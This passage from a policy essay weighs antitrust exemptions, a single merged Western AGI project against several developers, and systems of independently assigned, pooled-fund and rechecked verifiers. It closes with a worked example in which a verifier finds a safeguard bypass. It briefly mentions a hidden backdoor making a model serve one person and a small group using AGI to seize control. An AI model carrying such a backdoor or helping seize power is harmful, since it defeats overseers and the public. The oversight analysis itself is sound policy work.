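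American officials have been sceptical. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concrete concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

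#### An official in the room

A safe harbour could be limited to meetings that a public official attends. The official would set the agenda, keep the record and end any discussion of prices, customers or release dates. Developers could share information about attacks, safeguards and accidents, but a decision to slow down would have to come from the public authority.

The official would also be there to prevent an agreement like the German carmakers'. An official with enough expertise could ask why every developer had chosen the same weak safeguard. Sending such officials to meetings would take up scarce experts' time, though, and executives could still make deals in private. Developers could exchange urgent warnings immediately, rather than wait for a meeting, and send the official a copy.

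### Merging or limiting developers

A single merged developer would have no domestic rival to collude with or race against. In the usual proposal, the leading Western developers become one project to build AGI, probably with close government involvement. OpenAI's charter contains a voluntary version, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. But as Felstead notes, the charter doesn't define such a project or how close to AGI it must be.

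#### The case for one project

In Gan's model, a lone developer would move as slowly as several developers under a common rule, because it would have no rival to beat. The chance of catastrophe would be 6%, compared with 75% for three developers racing. But the 6% figure assumes that no other developer exists. If one equally capable Chinese developer kept racing, merging three Western developers would cut the number of racers from four to two and the chance of catastrophe from 81% to 53%.

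A merger also helps if each developer adds a separate risk. If five projects each had an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be 23%. A single project would be safer unless its own risk exceeded 23%. An overseer could also concentrate its experts at one organisation, and would no longer have to work out whether four others were cheating.

A single Western project might also improve security. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) points out that a single project would have fewer security systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection against spies. If the project increased the West's lead over China, it could also slow down at the most dangerous stage without falling behind.

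#### The case against

Each of these gains could be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project might race each other, and regulation could slow several projects without merging them. China might respond by merging its own developers and trying harder to steal the Western project's models. If politicians had justified the merger as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to approve a pause, even with a longer lead. Forethought therefore can't tell whether a merger would make racing with China better or worse.

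The most serious objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power. With no competitor forcing it to sell its best systems, the project could keep them for itself or its political allies. A small group might then be able to seize permanent control of a country. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI could decide what happens next in the world. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay against a single dominant project, argues that several projects would ease much of this concern.

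A single project would also be harder to oversee. An overseer could no longer compare its defences with those of its peers, as FAR.AI did. Fewer independent experts could recognise a hidden flaw, such as secret training that made a model serve one person. Stopping the project would mean stopping the country's entire AGI effort, and if the government owned or depended on the project, the same officials might be responsible for both its success and its safety.

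A single project would also be a single point of failure. Its staff might all trust the same faulty safety method, and no rival would have tried another. Several projects can miss the same problem too, but they at least have a chance to notice if their results differ. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that the EU's antitrust chief also sees a safety benefit in competition.

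In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), the computer scientist Andy Konwinski argued more broadly that safety depends on many people being able to find and correct mistakes, as in medicine and aviation. His example is a policy under which Anthropic could secretly make a model's answers worse when someone seemed to be using the model to train a competitor. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected.

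Konwinski wants universities, companies and governments to create a research commons with access to frontier-scale computing. The commons would help outsiders find errors, but if it built its own frontier models, it would be another developer to oversee. His argument is a clearer case for giving more researchers access to existing models than for adding another developer.

Forethought tentatively concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it is very uncertain about this. It thinks a well-designed project could limit the damage by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, but doubts that a project with so much power would keep obeying such limits. Without competition to force a company to serve customers, a rule requiring it to do so lasts only as long as somebody can enforce it.

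A merger would also need a government powerful enough to take over several of the world's most valuable companies. Such a government could instead impose a common rule on them, which in Gan's model would reduce racing just as much. The main reason to prefer a merger would be that officials couldn't tell whether separate companies were obeying the rule. If that is the problem, embedded evaluators are worth trying first, since a government can remove them much more easily than it can break up a merged project.

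#### A limit of two or three

A government could instead license only two or three developers. This would still allow some comparison between developers and keep some independent centres of power. In Gan's model, going from four racing developers to three lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 6 percentage points, while going from three to two lowers it by 22.

A limit would also make each licence so valuable that developers would lobby hard to get one and to deny it to others. A new company with safer methods might never get in. The overseer might also hesitate to suspend any developer if there were only two or three permanent licence holders. Ordinary merger control is a better use of competition law. A government can block mergers between leading developers to stop the industry from becoming too concentrated, without fixing the number of companies in advance.

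### Assigning, paying and checking the verifiers

Having several developers makes it harder to keep verifiers independent, because each developer is a potential client. Four changes would weaken the developers' influence over verifiers, and the first three were part of the successful trial in Gujarat.

#### Assignment by lot

A public authority could pick a verifier at random from those with the right skills and no financial ties to the developer. This would prevent verifier shopping.

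Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but frontier AI may have only three verifiers. If one is excluded for a conflict of interest, random assignment between the other two gives a developer an even chance of getting the one it prefers. A new verifier also has to learn how the developer's systems work. If this takes six weeks and the assignment changes every year, it takes up more than a tenth of the verifier's time. Assignments of two or three years would waste less time but give the two sides longer to become friendly.

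Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent developers from shopping for favourable auditors, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors. These measures would be easier to introduce than assigning auditors to developers, but weaker, because a developer could still give its next contract to a different auditor.

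#### Payment from a pooled fund

Developers could pay a levy into a fund that pays verifiers a fixed fee high enough to cover proper work. Brundage and colleagues want researchers to urgently explore alternatives to having the audited company pay its auditor.

The levy would have to be based on something like research spending, so that a developer couldn't reduce its bill by getting a better result. Pooling also creates a risk, because a developer that supplied 60% of the fund could pressure every verifier at once by threatening to withhold its share. The levy should therefore be compulsory, with rates that lawmakers fix several years ahead.

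#### Random rechecks

A verifier paid a fixed fee profits most by doing as little as possible, so somebody has to check its work. If inspectors redo the work behind a random fifth of its results, they could easily miss an isolated fabrication but would probably detect repeated cheating. They have a 20% chance of catching one invented result and an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten.

Rechecks take experts away from testing new models. They can also lead inspectors to accuse an honest verifier of an error, because small differences in method can change the results of AI tests. Inspectors should first repeat the test exactly, to see whether the verifier reported the result truthfully. They could then check a few results with a different method to look for blind spots they share with the verifier.

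#### An auditor of auditors

In a 2026 proposal, Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American companies' accounts. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Many in the group work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI, so they may benefit from a larger auditing industry, but this recommendation would subject some of them to closer scrutiny.

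They also want every audit to state how much confidence it supports on a four-level scale, so a customer could see when two "passed" audits weren't equally thorough. The first level describes the best current practice, and the second requires more access to private information and less reliance on what the developer says. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the developer, but nobody can yet carry out audits at the top two levels.

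Mehta also proposes comparing them by the number of hours experts spend attacking a model, with each hour weighted by the tester's independence and access. In Mehta's example, full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1 and access only through the ordinary customer interface has a weight of 0.2, so 500 hours of testing through the interface count the same as 100 hours with full access if the testers are equally independent. Mehta would discount hours that repeat what others have already tested.

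The body could also combine findings from different verifiers. An attack that works on one developer's model may work on others, and a verifier with only one client has no way to know whether it does. Mehta suggests that a public coordinator collect reports of such attacks from several licensed private regulators, and that developers' employees take no part in judging reports from their own company.

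A body that sets one standard for all verifiers can spread a mistake to all of them. Because there are so few verifiers, the body would also need penalties milder than closing one, such as barring a verifier from one kind of test until its results improve.

### One lead with the power to stop

In the experiments with teams of AI agents, appointing a lead helped on some tasks but not others. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that with human overseers, an identifiable person needs the power to stop a decision and must answer for failing to use it. They compare this to a rocket launch, where any station can hold the countdown by reporting "no-go".

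A developer or supervisor should also show that the power to stop a model is real by publishing who holds it, when it took effect, and whether anyone has ever used or tested it. The number of decisions that changed after somebody objected may be the most informative figure, since a good objection can solve a problem before anyone needs to stop a model.

They also propose publishing how long developers take to build a model and how long overseers take to check it. If a developer finishes a new model every 60 days and its only verifier needs 90 days to check one, the verifier can check four of the six models finished each year. The public could see the backlog growing, and either the overseers would need more staff or the developer would have to slow down.

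A lead who expects blame for every accident may refuse too often. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates low by turning away the sickest patients. They propose judging the lead's decisions by the evidence and reasoning behind them, even when they turn out badly. An emergency stop could also expire after two weeks unless a public authority confirmed it, which would limit the damage from one person's mistake.

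### Approval from everyone for the gravest decisions

Requiring approval from all three verifiers stops more of the dangerous releases, but with the error rates used earlier it would block 27% of safe models, compared with 10% for one verifier. The developer would also have to wait for the slowest of the three.

This is a reason to require three approvals only for the few decisions that could do irreversible harm. For 44 safe models a year, requiring three approvals for every model would take 132 reviews and wrongly block about 12 models. If only the five most dangerous models needed three approvals and the rest needed one, it would take 54 reviews and wrongly block about five. The difficult part would then be identifying the five most dangerous models before review. The developer shouldn't decide this, because it will usually prefer the easier route.

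### An illustration with five developers and three verifiers

In a hypothetical arrangement, five developers pay a compulsory levy into a fund. A public authority uses the fund to pay three verifiers and assigns them by lot. A separate inspection body rechecks their work. The law lets one verifier approve an ordinary model, but all three must approve a model that exceeds a danger threshold.

On day 1, developer C tells the authority that it wants to release a new model. The authority's first tests suggest that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, so the release needs three approvals. Verifier X accepted free computing credits from C last year, so it can't take part. The authority's own testers replace X, and Y is chosen by lot to lead.

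The head of Y's team is now responsible for judging the model as a whole. She can also order C to stop using the model internally for up to 14 days, but doesn't need to. All three teams get the same access as C's own safety staff. Each starts with a different method and writes its conclusion before seeing the others', so that none can leave the work to another.

On day 31, they compare results. Y and the authority's testers approve the model, but Z has found a way around its safeguards that works in three attempts out of ten, so the release is on hold. If C could have chosen its own verifier and had chosen Y, it would have released the model that day.

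C has a week to correct factual errors, and it argues that Z relied on access that customers won't have. The inspection body tries the same attack from an ordinary customer account and succeeds twice in ten attempts. It also repeats a random fifth of the other two teams' tests and finds that they reported their results truthfully. The authority sends the details of the attack to A, B, D and E so that they can check their own models, but tells them nothing about C's capabilities or plans.

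On day 40, the head of Y's team signs the refusal and publishes a summary of her reasons. C appeals five days later to three people who had no part in the decision and have no ties to C or the verifiers. They decide whether the verifiers followed the published standard and whether the evidence supports the refusal, without repeating the tests. The model stays on hold until they decide.

On day 60, the panel upholds the refusal but requires C only to block the attack and its close variants. Z had wanted C to remove all of the model's advanced biology features. C changes its safeguards, Z and the inspection body test them again, and all three teams approve the model on day 76.

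The objection delayed the release by 45 days. This objection was justified, but if three verifiers wrongly block 27% of safe models and each mistake also takes 45 days to correct, safe models in this category will wait an average of 12 extra days. If C still disagreed with the panel, it could go to court, which would take much longer.

Suppose the five developers release 55 models a year, ten of them dangerous enough to need three approvals. If an ordinary review takes one team two weeks and each review of a dangerous model takes four, the reviews take 210 team-weeks a year. Rechecking a fifth of that work adds 42. Six teams could do all of this if each worked 46 weeks a year and no two developers released models at the same time. But developers often release models close together, so the arrangement would need spare teams, or some developers would have to wait.

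The inspection body still has to find out why Y and the authority's testers missed the attack. If they used different methods and were unlucky, the arrangement worked as intended. If both relied on the same published list of known attacks, their two approvals gave little more assurance than one, and the authority will have to change how it divides the next review.
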